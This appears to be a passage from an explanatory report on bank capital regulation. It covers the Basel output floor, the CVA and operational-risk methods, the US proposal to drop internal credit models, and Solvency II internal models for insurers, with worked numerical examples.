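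Banks with approved models for both counterparty exposure and the market risk of bonds calculated this requirement with their own VaR model. They simulated changes in each company's credit spread and recalculated the adjustment. But many companies that use derivatives have no traded bonds or credit insurance from which to read a spread. For a medium-sized exporter, a bank would have to use the average spread of companies with a similar rating, industry and region. The model also held the exposure fixed, so it missed losses that arise when, for example, a fall in a currency increases what the company owes.

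In 2017 the Committee concluded that CVA was more complex than most trading positions and that banks could not model it robustly and prudently. It replaced the VaR route with two methods. In the basic approach, the bank applies the regulator's risk weights to its exposure to each counterparty. In the standardised approach, which needs the supervisor's approval, the bank calculates how much its CVA would change if spreads, interest rates, exchange rates and other market prices moved slightly. The regulator sets how large a move to assume and how far different moves offset each other.

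The standardised approach still depends on the bank's own software, because the bank has to project its exposures to calculate the sensitivities. However, the bank no longer chooses the severity of the shock. The American proposal would use both of the Committee's methods, and the agencies estimate that it would reduce the nine companies' RWA for CVA from $280 billion to $207 billion.

### Objections to the formulas

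A fixed formula gives the same result for any two banks with the same inputs, even if their risks differ. ABA Banking Journal (2024), published by an American bankers' association, called the business indicator "a fairly crude proxy" and argued that the 2023 American proposal greatly overstated extreme operational losses compared with past experience. The second criticism is hard to assess because a few decades of records can't show how large a one-in-1,000-year loss would be, which is also why the AMA failed.

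The complaint about crudeness is stronger. Two banks with the same income can have very different controls, and where the multiplier is 1, both need the same capital. Travis Hill chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the American agencies behind the 2026 proposal. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that he was sceptical that "a complex, standardized formula" could measure operational risk accurately and asked for comments on a simpler one. A simpler formula would be no more sensitive to a bank's controls, but it would be cheaper and wouldn't look more precise than it is.

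Banks want lower capital requirements as well as a better formula. In the Financial Services Forum's *Joint trades comment on regulatory capital and standardized approach for risk-weighted assets* (2026), trade groups asked for a coefficient of 12% for banks of every size, because the Federal Reserve's stress tests already make banks hold capital against operational losses. In the example, this would cut the BIC from €720 million under the Basel Committee's bands to €600 million.

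Another objection concerns incentives. American Banker's *Easing capital rules will require banks to rediscover self discipline* asks whether banks will still hold enough capital for their operational risks when the formula no longer rewards better risk management. The AMA gave banks a reason to collect loss data and study what had gone wrong, but a multiplier of 1 removes that incentive. However, the Basel standard still requires banks to disclose their losses when their country sets the multiplier to 1, and banks have their own reasons to prevent fraud. The objection is stronger against the American proposal because it would reduce some of the data collection that regulators had planned in 2023.

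Counting past losses creates a different problem, because a bank with high losses may gain from keeping poor data. If the bank in the example has average losses of €96 million but its loss data are too poor to use, the standard's minimum is the BIC of €720 million, €174 million less than its actual losses would require. The Basel Committee therefore allows, but doesn't require, supervisors to impose a multiplier above 1 on such a bank.

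Banks can also influence the inputs to a fixed formula. In April 2026 the EBA criticised a European Commission plan to let banks combine two ways of separating their trading book from their other business when they calculate the indicator. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA opinion on European Commission's amendments relating to the final draft RTS* (2026) reports that the EBA feared regulatory arbitrage. In the example, the bank's trading profit of €0.4 billion and its loss of €0.2 billion elsewhere add €0.6 billion to the indicator. If both results fell in the same book, they would offset each other and add only €0.2 billion, which would lower the bank's capital requirement by €60 million before any adjustment for past losses.

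## Setting a floor under the modelled total

A bank can keep every estimate above the input floors and still report total risk-weighted assets (RWA) that are too low. The output floor requires the total to be at least 72.5% of the RWA the bank would have under the regulator's standardised approaches, even if its models produce a lower figure.

### The calculation

Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* (2026), a bank with approved models calculates its RWA twice and uses the higher result:

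RWA = max(RWA under the bank's approved methods, 72.5% × RWA under standardised approaches only)

Both totals cover credit, market and operational risk. In the standardised total, the bank cannot use the IRB approach or its own models for market risk and counterparty exposure. Operational risk is the same in both totals, because the Committee has already abolished the models for it.

Suppose a mortgage lender has £9 billion of CET1 capital, modelled RWA of £60 billion and standardised RWA of £100 billion. Without the floor, its CET1 ratio is 15%. With the floor, it must count £72.5 billion of RWA, and the ratio drops to 12.4%, although its loans and capital are unchanged. It would need another £1.9 billion of CET1 capital to get back to 15%.

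Now compare it with a mixed lender that has the same capital and the same standardised total.

| RWA, £ billion | Mortgage lender, modelled | Mortgage lender, standardised | Mixed lender, modelled | Mixed lender, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 35 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Company loans | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Loans without a model | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Operational risk | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
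| **Total** | **60** | **100** | **80** | **100** |

The mixed lender's modelled total of £80 billion is above the £72.5 billion floor, so its CET1 ratio stays at 11.25%. Both banks' models halve the RWA for mortgages and cut those for company loans by a quarter. The floor raises the first bank's requirement because of its mix of loans, not because its models are worse. The mixed lender's model could cut its mortgage RWA further, from £10 billion to £2.5 billion, before the floor had any effect.

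### One floor for the whole bank

The Basel Committee's *Capital floors* (2014) proposed a floor based on standardised approaches to replace the transitional floors tied to Basel I. The Committee wanted protection against errors in models, more comparable capital ratios and a minimum level of capital across the banking system. It then had to decide whether to apply the floor to each type of risk or only to the total.

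Separate floors are never more lenient than a single one, because a high figure for one risk can't make up for a low figure for another. In the Committee's example, a bank has modelled RWA of 76 and standardised RWA of 140, so an aggregate floor of 72.5% is 101.5. Applying the 72.5% separately to credit, market and operational risk would give 104.8. Applying it to each class of loans as well would give 108.1.

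That last gap comes entirely from 24 of RWA that the bank doesn't model. These RWA count in full in the bank's own total but at only 72.5% in the floor, which leaves 6.6 of room for low modelled results elsewhere.

The Committee's secretary-general, William Coen, confirmed that it would choose the aggregate version, which left banks more flexibility in using models, according to *Basel opts for aggregate bank capital output floor*. The Committee was also setting input floors and stopping banks from modelling the portfolios where models were least reliable, so it had other ways to address individual weaknesses. However, an aggregate floor can miss a very bad model in one part of a large, varied bank.

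### How 72.5% was agreed

The level of the floor came from bargaining. In March 2016 the Committee was considering anything from 60% to 90%. American officials wanted a high floor, while France and Germany wanted a low one or none. The Committee hoped to finish around the end of 2016, but in January 2017 it had to postpone the meeting meant to approve the reforms. Regnology's *Basel III finalization* calls the floor the major stumbling block for the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee. By late 2017 they were arguing over whether to set it at 70% or 75%, and in December they settled on the midpoint, 72.5%.

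Countries disagreed because a global floor would raise capital requirements more in some countries than in others. European banks keep many low-risk mortgages that American banks would sell, and they lend to many companies without credit ratings, for which the standardised weight is 100%. Large American banks already had to meet their requirements under both a standardised and a modelled calculation, so the floor would change less for them. *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks* reports a later Committee estimate that the floor would determine the requirement at 41% of the European banks sampled, 6% of those in the Americas and 34% of those elsewhere.

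Nothing in this history shows that 72.5% came from measuring how wrong models tend to be. The mortgage lender would have a CET1 ratio of 12.9% with a floor of 70% and 12.0% with a floor of 75%. That difference is fairly small compared with the drop from the 15% it would report without a floor, so having a floor probably matters more than where in that range it is set.

### The phase-in and Europe's exceptions

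Opponents of a high floor also won a slow phase-in. The last column of the table shows what the mortgage lender's CET1 ratio would be in the EU if its loans and capital stayed the same.

| From 1 January | Basel standard | EU | UK | Lender's CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 60% | 50% | – | 15.0% |
| 2026 | 65% | 55% | – | 15.0% |
| 2027 | 70% | 60% | 60% | 15.0% |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 65% | 65% | 13.8% |
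| 2029 | 72.5% | 70% | 70% | 12.9% |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 12.4% |

Britain joins the EU's transition two years late and skips the first two steps, which Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) describes as the same transition with a delayed start. JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026* explains that EU banks already use the new standardised approach to market risk to calculate the floor, although their actual market-risk requirement still follows the old rules.

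During the phase-in, a country may also limit the increase in a bank's RWA to 25%. In the Committee's example, this would hold the bank's RWA at 95 instead of 101.5. The EU has adopted the limit until the end of 2029. The limit wouldn't help the mortgage lender, whose RWA rise by only 21%.

The EU added exceptions of its own, which lower the standardised total and therefore the floor. Until the end of 2032, a bank may give an unrated company a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank estimates the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5%. Member states may also let banks with very low losses on home mortgages use lower weights for those loans. The part of the loan up to 55% of the property's value gets 10% instead of 20%. The next part, up to 80% of the value, gets 45% instead of 75%, though the 45% weight starts rising in 2030.

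The company exception is awkward because it brings the bank's own estimate back into a calculation meant to be independent of it. If a bank has €10 billion of loans to unrated companies and lowers their PDs from 0.52% to 0.5%, its standardised RWA fall by €3.5 billion and its floor by about €2.5 billion. The exception was made because few European companies have ratings and many unrated ones are safe, but it gives a bank whose estimates are just above the threshold a strong reason to lower them.

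In October 2025 the Basel Committee counted the floor as in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions. Canada has had floors based on standardised approaches since it first allowed models in 2008, according to the *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from OSFI, the country's bank regulator. The American proposal has no output floor. Wilkes (2026) reported in *Europe's next chore* that this leaves the EU with difficult decisions about its own.

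### Which banks the floor affects

The floor determined the RWA of only two EU banks at the end of 2025, but the EBA expects the number to reach 33 once the phase-in and the exceptions have ended. The projections come from an EBA release, carried by Mondo Visione as *The European Banking Sector Enters Period Of Geopolitical Uncertainty* (2026), and assume that banks' balance sheets don't change. The minimum requirement for Tier 1 capital (CET1 plus certain perpetual bonds) would rise by an average of 4.7%, and the average CET1 ratio would fall from 16.3% to about 15.3%.

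Most of the projected capital shortfall comes at the end of the phase-in. The EBA projects no shortfall before 2030, a shortfall of €425 million in that year and €12.7 billion under the full rules. An earlier EBA analysis, described in *EU banks set for 6.7% capital hike on output floor tweaks removal*, warned of a sudden increase when the exceptions expire between 2030 and 2033. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) put the full effect at €500 billion of RWA. That is about 5% of the €10.2 trillion the EBA reports for the sector, so the two estimates roughly agree.

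The Basel Committee's figures cover the whole of the final Basel III package, not just the floor. The latest figures, from the end of 2025, show an average rise of 2.2% in the Tier 1 minimum for large international banks and a fall in their CET1 ratio from 13.9% to 13.6%, according to *Basileia III* (Alves, 2026). The estimated rise was 1.7% six months earlier, but the Committee attributes most of the change to a larger sample. *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) reports an estimated rise of 1.8% for global systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the financial system.

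According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026), which uses data from June 2025, requirements for large banks would rise by 1.0% in Europe and 3.9% outside Europe and the Americas, and fall by 1.7% in the Americas. Market risk was the main cause of higher risk-weighted requirements at large banks. At the 49 smaller banks in the sample, the main cause was the output floor, which alone added 3.6%.

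Specialisation probably explains why the floor matters more for the smaller banks. A large bank usually has trading, operational risk and unmodelled loans that raise its modelled total, as the mixed lender does, while a small mortgage bank may have little besides mortgages. *EU implementation of Basel III reform completed*, published on pfandbrief.market, a site covering the covered-bond industry, says lenders with many very low-risk home loans are hit particularly hard.

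The effects also vary among British banks. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, reported that the new rules will raise RWA at Barclays, while Lloyds expects to benefit. These outcomes too reflect all the reforms together.

### Are safe mortgages the wrong target?

Banks' main complaint is that the floor makes them hold too much capital against safe loans. For example, a bank might lend €200,000 against a home worth €300,000, estimating a 0.3% probability of default (PD) and a loss of 10% of the loan if the borrower defaults (LGD). The table compares the capital the bank needs under its own model and under the floor, as if the floor applied to this loan alone.

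| Basis | Risk weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 5.4% | €865 |
| 72.5% of the standardised weight, with the EU exception | 11.7% | €1,870 |
| 72.5% of the standardised weight, without it | 21.5% | €3,440 |

A fourfold increase looks excessive in countries where borrowers rarely default on their mortgages. Swedish banks were an early example, and Deutsche Bank's researchers expected them to be among the hardest hit by the 2014 proposal, according to GlobalCapital's *Swedes hit hardest by Basel capital floor*.

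In 2014 Sweden's own supervisor set a minimum average risk weight of 25% for Swedish mortgages because it didn't trust the low modelled weights. Losses on these mortgages had been very small, but years of low losses are weak evidence of how large losses would be in a severe housing crash. Ireland's mortgage losses were also low until house prices roughly halved after 2007, and by 2013 about one mortgage in eight was more than 90 days behind on payments.

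The right amount of capital depends on how bad a crash it should cover. If the bank loses 10% on each default, €865 per loan is enough for about 4% of borrowers to default. If it loses 30%, €865 covers only 1.4% of them, while €3,440 covers 5.7%. Many low-loss countries have full recourse to the borrower's income and generous unemployment benefits, which are real reasons to expect fewer defaults. These make a decent case for some relief, but a weak one for accepting the model's 5.4%, because they don't show that the figure should be that low.

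### Incentives once the floor applies

When the floor determines a bank's capital requirement, the capital needed for its next loan depends only on the loan's standardised weight. Suppose the mortgage lender replaces £5 billion of loans to strong unrated companies, which have a modelled weight of 40%, with loans to weak ones, which have a modelled weight of 140%. The standardised weight is 100% for both, so the floor stays at £72.5 billion while modelled RWA rise from £60 billion to £65 billion. The bank earns more interest on the same capital.

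This is a milder form of the old problem with Basel I, because the standardised approach now distinguishes between borrowers by their ratings and between mortgages by the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The models also still limit how much extra risk a bank near the floor can take without needing more capital. Once the bank has added £12.5 billion of modelled RWA, its modelled total overtakes the floor and any further risk raises its capital requirement.

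Models remain very valuable to the mortgage lender, despite the complaint that the floor makes them pointless. Giving them all up would raise its RWA from £72.5 billion to £100 billion. But lowering its modelled total further, even with a better model, would no longer reduce its requirement. It could even stop modelling company loans and save the cost of maintaining that model, because its modelled total would rise only to £65 billion, still below the floor. The floor therefore removes an incentive to improve models and also an incentive to understate risk. On the evidence from German and American banks, the second effect seems at least as important.

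The floor also makes the capital requirement more stable. If a recession pushed the lender's modelled RWA from £60 billion to £70 billion, its ratio without a floor would fall from 15% to 12.9%, even if it had lost no money. With the floor, the ratio would stay at 12.4%.

Some supervisors now think better models have made a strict floor less necessary. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reported on 1 December that the deputy head of the French supervisor, the ACPR, argues that the ECB's targeted review and later repairs have already dealt with the variation in banks' risk-weighted assets. The ACPR wants permanent changes to the floor, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that, of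 the options under discussion, making the temporary exceptions permanent would cut requirements the most by 2033.

The ACPR's argument relies heavily on the review, but there is limited evidence that the review brought banks' results closer together. A floor also protects against defects that nobody has found yet, and fixing the known ones doesn't remove the need for that protection.

### When the standardised weights are wrong

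The floor can be no better than the risk weights used to calculate it. Most countries give their own government's debt in domestic currency a weight of 0%, and 72.5% of zero is zero, so the floor adds no protection for that debt. Legislators can also lower the floor by reducing a weight while leaving the 72.5% unchanged, as the EU's exceptions do.

Defenders of the floor can reply that a regulator's fixed weight for mortgages may be too high or too low, but it is public and the same for every bank, and a bank can't lower it for itself when capital runs short. The weight also only has to be roughly right, because the floor only limits how low the total can go, and the models still apply above it. With the full floor, no bank's capital ratio can be more than 38% higher than under the standardised approaches (1 divided by 0.725), a limit that investors never had before.

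### The leverage ratio as a second backstop

Basel III's other limit, the leverage ratio, uses no risk weights. A bank needs Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, and the largest global banks need more. The table compares three banks, each with £200 billion of exposures. The risk-weighted requirement is 8.5%, which is the Tier 1 minimum of 6% plus the standard buffer of 2.5%.

| Tier 1 capital needed, £ billion | Modelled RWA | Standardised RWA | From the models | From the output floor | From the leverage ratio |
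|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of government bonds | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **6.0** |
| Mortgage lender | 60 | 100 | 5.1 | **6.2** | 6.0 |
| Company lender | 110 | 190 | 9.4 | **11.7** | 6.0 |

The leverage ratio requires capital from the bond holder, for which both risk-weighted calculations require almost none. In general, it sets the requirement when RWA are below about 35% of exposures, because the 3% leverage requirement divided by the 8.5% risk-weighted requirement is about 0.35. But it requires the same capital from the company lender and the bond holder if their exposures are the same size.

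The output floor raises the company lender's low modelled figure, while the leverage ratio requirement is far too low to affect it. For the mortgage lender, the two limits are nearly the same. The floor raises its risk-weighted requirement by £1.1 billion, but the leverage ratio already required the bank to hold £6 billion, so its actual requirement rises by less than £0.2 billion. The Basel Committee's figures show the same overlap for smaller banks. Their risk-weighted requirements would rise by 3.4%, mostly because of the floor, but the leverage ratio would then add less on top, which offsets 2.6 points of the rise and leaves a total increase of 0.8%.

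Large banks are on average well above the 3% minimum leverage ratio, at 5.0% in Europe, 5.7% in the Americas and 7.0% elsewhere. The ratio has weaknesses too, because some countries have temporarily let banks exclude certain assets from the calculation.

A moderate error at a diversified bank triggers neither the floor nor the leverage ratio minimum. In the German data, PDs for the same company were low enough to make the capital requirement about 11% to 15% too small. Suppose the mixed lender's company-loan model has an error at the top of that range. The bank reports RWA of £30 billion for those loans when the correct figure is £35.3 billion, so its true total is £85.3 billion. The £80 billion total it reports is still well above the floor of £72.5 billion. If it has £200 billion of exposures, its leverage ratio is 4.5%, which is also well above the minimum, so only someone who checks the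 model itself will find the missing £5.3 billion.

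## Deciding whether to keep credit models at all: the United States and Europe

Finding an error like the mixed lender's takes an inspector, and the ECB's inspectors found severe defects in most of the credit models they examined. A regulator can respond by repairing the models and limiting how far they can lower a bank's capital requirements, as the EU and Britain have chosen to do. Or it can stop using banks' own estimates to set capital for loans, as American regulators have proposed.

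### The case for simple rules

The best-known argument for ending the models is in *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole. Andrew Haldane was then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without calculating the frisbee's path.

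Haldane and Madouros mainly argue that a model with many parameters, estimated from a short history, will fit accidents of that history as if they were permanent patterns. A large bank may need to estimate several thousand PDs and LGDs for its loans, typically from 20 to 30 years of data, which is barely one cycle from crisis to crisis. They cite research on investing in which splitting money equally between assets beat more sophisticated strategies unless the investor had about 250 years of data.

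This argument applies more to some models than to others. A PD for a grade with 100,000 credit-card customers is close to a plain average of yearly default rates, so there is little to overfit. Overfitting is a far greater risk in a trading model that estimates millions of correlations, or in a rating model that uses 15 variables to explain a dozen defaults.

Haldane and Madouros also tested which capital ratio better predicted bank failures in the crisis. They took about 100 banks with more than $100 billion of assets each at the end of 2006. They counted a bank as failed if it went into resolution or needed government intervention. They then repeated the test on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small.

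| | Large international banks | American banks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Leverage ratio | Predicted failure (significant at 1%) | Not significant at 10% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | Not significant | Predicted failure (significant at 1%) |

The large banks that failed had entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. The American result is the reverse. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for simple banks. Alternatively, because American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, those that wanted more risk may have bought riskier assets, which only a risk-weighted ratio reflects.

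The large-bank result is weaker evidence against internal models than it looks. At the end of 2006, banks were only about to start using Basel II's credit models. If the capital ratios date from then, banks had calculated the credit part mostly with Basel I's fixed weights. The result would then be evidence against risk weights in general, including the broad standardised weights that Haldane and Madouros wanted instead of models.

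They thought a floor was not enough, because the bank still has to build the model and the supervisor still has to check it. They wanted to remove models from the rules and put the leverage ratio on a more equal footing with the risk-weighted ratio. They would have kept both because a leverage ratio alone encourages banks to take more risk per pound of assets. They also thought a 3% leverage ratio was too low. In their sample, a ratio of about 4% would have best separated the banks that failed from those that survived, and the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure.

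Behn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the German loan data, but for a different reason. They argue that sophisticated rules can backfire when supervisors can't easily detect strategic reporting. Haldane's problem would shrink as banks collected more data, but this one would remain because a bank with excellent data can still report a PD that is too low.

### Replacing banks' models with the regulator's

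Daniel Tarullo, who had criticised Basel II as a law professor, was a Federal Reserve governor when he proposed discarding the IRB approach in *Rethinking the Aims of Prudential Regulation* (2014). He thought its complexity made gaming and mistakes more likely, and that investors could learn little from it about a bank's assets. Because its risk estimates came from a short stretch of past data, he also expected them to fall in good times, rise in bad ones and miss extreme losses.

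*Bank capital requirements*, Money and Banking's response to Tarullo's speech, expressed the same dissatisfaction but gave priority to a different problem, that banks' models give different results for the same assets. Better supervision might fix that, but it would do less to address Tarullo's concern about extreme losses, which a short data history doesn't include.

Tarullo wanted to use stress tests instead to make capital requirements respond to risk. In these tests, the Federal Reserve assumes a severe recession and estimates each bank's losses without relying on the bank's own loss estimates. Since 2020 the result has determined the size of a buffer on top of the minimum requirement. A bank whose CET1 ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the test needs a buffer of roughly 3.5 percentage points.

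Unlike Haldane's simple rules, this approach keeps a complicated model, but the regulator owns it. That removes the conflict of interest, which on the German and American evidence is a large part of the problem. There are still few severe recessions to learn from, though, and a mistake in the regulator's model affects every bank at once.

Stress tests also involve a trade-off over secrecy. Recent proposals would make the tests more transparent, according to Federal Reserve staff in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), the memo behind the new American rules. Greater transparency lets banks plan their capital and point out errors, but it also lets them look for assets whose risk the regulator's model underestimates.

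### The case for repair

Since its review, the ECB has made banks repair their models. The main argument for this approach is that simple risk weights misstate risk and banks exploit the errors, as they could under Basel I.

To see how strong the argument is, suppose a bank has equal amounts of two kinds of company loan, with true PDs of 0.1% and 2%. Its model understates every PD by a quarter, about the gap in the German data. The alternative is one fixed weight, set by the regulator so that the total is exactly right for this mix. The table uses the 2004 formula with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

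| Loans | Correct risk weight | Biased model | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (PD 0.1%) | 29.7% | 25.0% | 72.3% |
| Risky (PD 2%) | 114.9% | 105.6% | 72.3% |
| Equal mix | 72.3% | 65.3% | 72.3% |

A model biased in the way the German ones were can still be better than a single fixed weight. When the bank holds an equal mix of safe and risky loans, the fixed weight requires the right amount of capital and the model requires about 10% too little. But the fixed weight gives the bank the same incentive to sell its safe loans that Basel I did. Once the bank holds only risky loans, its capital is 37% too low under the fixed weight and only 8% too low under the model.

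The example behind this defence assumes a constant bias, but both the German and the American studies found that banks with less capital reported lower PDs, so a model may understate risk most when the bank is weakest. Modern standardised approaches also weaken the defence, because their many risk weights provide some of the benefits of a model.

American banks, for example, now apply a 50% risk weight to any first mortgage that meets certain standards. According to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), the largest banks would instead use 20% if the loan is no more than half the property's value, 30% if it is between 60% and 80%, and 70% if it exceeds the value. Loans that depend on rental income would carry higher weights. An examiner can check a loan-to-value ratio from the loan file, but nobody can check a probability of default that way.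 Banks would generally keep using the property's value when they made the loan, so they couldn't lower their requirements by revaluing houses in a boom, and the weights wouldn't rise if prices collapsed.

Federal Reserve staff accept that crude capital requirements do damage. Aiken and colleagues write that excessive requirements for mortgage lending and servicing may have helped push that business out of banks. Their remedy was a more detailed table of risk weights.

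A regulator's table of risk weights can also be badly wrong for every bank at once. Euro-area banks could give Greek government bonds a weight of 0% until the 2012 restructuring, in which private holders gave up more than half of the bonds' face value. This is a fair argument for internal models, but an awkward one for European authorities, who have kept the 0% weight for their own governments' debt.

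The case for a fixed risk weight is much stronger for loans to large companies, which rarely default, than for credit cards and small-business loans, where supervisors can test and correct banks' estimates.

### How American regulators came to drop the models

The United States adopted the advanced approaches in a final rule of December 2007, published in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007). Congress took away most of their value in 2010 with the Collins Amendment, section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which forbids regulators to set any bank's capital requirements below those that apply to banks generally. Large American banks therefore calculate their capital ratios twice.

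The amendment amounts to an output floor of 100%. The mortgage lender in the earlier example, which has £9 billion of CET1 capital, would be much worse off.

| Rule | RWA that count, £ billion | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Models without a floor | 60 | 15.0% |
| Output floor of 72.5% | 72.5 | 12.4% |
| Collins Amendment | 100 | 9.0% |

A model can then raise a bank's capital requirement but can't reduce it below the standardised figure, and the bank still has to pay for the model. This helps explain why Aiken and colleagues judged that the advanced approaches had added complexity and burden "without commensurate benefits", and why few American banks would fight to keep them.

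Banks did fight the amount of capital required. In 2023 the agencies proposed replacing the advanced approaches with a new standardised calculation and adding an output floor (Davis Polk, 2023). Large banks would still have calculated their ratios twice, once with the new calculation and once with the existing standardised approach. The new calculation would have applied to every bank with at least $100 billion of assets (Simpson Thacher, 2026). The agencies estimated that it would raise the affected companies' CET1 requirements by about 16%. According to Mayer Brown, the proposal failed because of opposition from Congress, the industry and some Federal Reserve governors.

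The March 2026 version also ends the use of models for credit and operational risk, though banks may still use them for trading risk. It leaves one calculation instead of two. That calculation is compulsory mainly for the global systemically important banks and for others with at least $700 billion of assets or $75 billion of cross-border activity, and smaller banks may opt in. Only one governor voted against this version.

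The agencies' estimates for nine of the largest bank holding companies show what the change would do to credit risk.

| Method | Credit RWA, $ billion | Capital at 8%, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' models | 4,890 | 391 |
| Current standardised approach | 7,235 | 579 |
| March 2026 proposal | 6,165 | 493 |

The proposed figure is 26% above the modelled one but 15% below the current standardised one. Where the standardised total already sets the requirement, ending the models would therefore lower the capital needed for loans. The new $74 billion charge for operational risk would offset most of the $86 billion difference.

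These totals can't show whether the models understated risk. The current approach gives most companies a 100% risk weight however safe they are, so some of the gap must come from its crudeness.

Aiken and colleagues estimate that the new calculation would raise CET1 requirements by 1.4% across all the banks that must use it, because higher charges for trading slightly outweigh lower ones for lending. With a separate cut in the surcharge for systemically important banks, requirements would instead fall by 2.4%, and with changes to the stress tests as well, by 4.8%. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, that is about $42 billion, and results will vary widely between banks. Most of the relief thus comes from decisions unrelated to credit models, and a regulator could have dropped the models without granting it.

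The proposal is not simple in Haldane's sense either, since it and its companion proposals run to more than 1,500 pages, compared with 30 for Basel I.

Banks' own judgement still matters in the United States because the Dodd-Frank Act bars regulators from relying on rating agencies, so a bank's internal rating decides whether a company counts as investment grade, meaning well able to pay its debts. For countries that don't allow agency ratings in regulation, the Basel standard sets a weight of 65% for investment-grade companies and 100% for most others. A bank that reclassifies $10 billion of loans from the 100% weight to investment grade cuts its RWA by $3.5 billion.

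The 2023 version limited the lower weight to companies with publicly traded securities, which gave examiners some outside evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Special Collection Aggregate Release* (2026) shows $752 billion of on-balance-sheet corporate exposures that banks rated investment grade but that carried a 100% weight. If all of these moved to 65%, RWA would fall by $263 billion based on the banks' own ratings. But a yes-or-no rating gives a bank less room to shade its estimate than a PD does, because shading helps the bank only if it moves the company across the investment-grade line. Examiners could concentrate on the companies just above that line.

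On 1 December the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete the rules, and Bowman said this would give banks more certainty in planning their capital (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The Board is due to vote on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that cites the Board's meeting notice.

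### Why ending the models would cost more in Europe

European regulators have much the same evidence about models as American regulators, but abolishing models would raise risk-weighted assets (RWA) far more at European banks. Even with the full output floor, giving up all models would raise RWA by 38% at the mortgage lender and by 25% at the mixed lender. The Collins Amendment imposed most of that increase on American banks years ago.

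The EU could limit the increase in capital requirements by lowering the standardised weights at the same time. A cut of a fifth would keep the mixed lender's requirement at its original level. But the same weights apply to banks that have never used a model, which were 1,558 of the 1,603 banks in the German sample, and their requirements would fall by a fifth for reasons unrelated to their risk. To avoid that, the EU would need a separate table of weights for large banks. The American proposal does this to a small extent by setting mortgage weights five percentage points lower for the largest banks, because they also hold capital for operational risk.

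Europe also lacks the American substitute for banks' internal models. The EU's stress test relies largely on projections that banks make themselves under a common method. Before the ECB could replace the IRB approach with the stress test, as Tarullo proposed for the United States, it would have to build its own loss models for banks in some 20 countries with different bankruptcy laws and housing markets.

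## How insurance supervisors approve insurers' own models

European insurance regulators let firms use their own models far more widely than bank regulators do. Under Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers since January 2016, an insurer can calculate its entire capital requirement with its own model if its supervisor gives permission. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU and has since changed parts of them.

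### One target, two ways to calculate it

An insurer's capital is roughly the amount by which its assets exceed what it owes policyholders. The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) is the capital an insurer needs to have only a 0.5% (one-in-200) chance of losing more than all of it over the next twelve months.

An insurer without an internal model uses the standard formula. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, explains in its *Study on Diversification in Internal Models* (2024) that the formula sets separate capital requirements for market, default, life, health and non-life risk and combines them using fixed correlations. The insurer then adds operational risk in full and deducts the tax that a large loss would save it. A full internal model replaces the whole calculation. A partial model covers only some risks, such as storm damage, and the standard formula covers the rest.

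*Model use and misuse* (Rule, 2019), a speech by the PRA's head of insurance supervision, describes how a life insurer typically builds a model. The insurer estimates a range of one-year outcomes for each risk, such as interest rates, property prices and how long its customers live. It decides how these risks depend on each other and generates hundreds of thousands of combined scenarios. Revaluing every policy in every scenario would take too long, so it uses a proxy model, a set of simpler equations that approximates the full valuation. With 200,000 scenarios, the SCR is roughly the 1,000th-largest loss.

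A bank has much less freedom than an insurer with a full model. The bank puts its PDs and LGDs into a formula whose correlations and confidence level the Basel Committee chose, then adds the resulting credit requirement to those for other risks. The insurer estimates how likely losses of every size are and how far a good result on one risk will offset a bad result on another.

### What the correlation is worth

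Suppose an insurer needs £80 million for market risk alone (*A*) and £60 million for non-life risk alone (*B*). With a correlation of *ρ*, the standard formula combines them as:

SCR = √(A² + B² + 2 × ρ × A × B)

| Correlation | SCR, £ million | Reduction from the simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 121.7 | 13% |
| 0.25 (standard formula) | 111.4 | 20% |
| 0 | 100.0 | 29% |

An insurer that uses a correlation of 0 instead of 0.25 needs 10% less capital, although its estimate of each risk is the same.

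An insurer can hardly tell from its own records which correlation between two risks is right. If the risks are independent, both will have a one-in-ten bad year at the same time once a century on average. With a correlation of 0.25 and normally distributed results, that will happen about once in 52 years. In 20 years of data, the insurer should expect 0.2 such years in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

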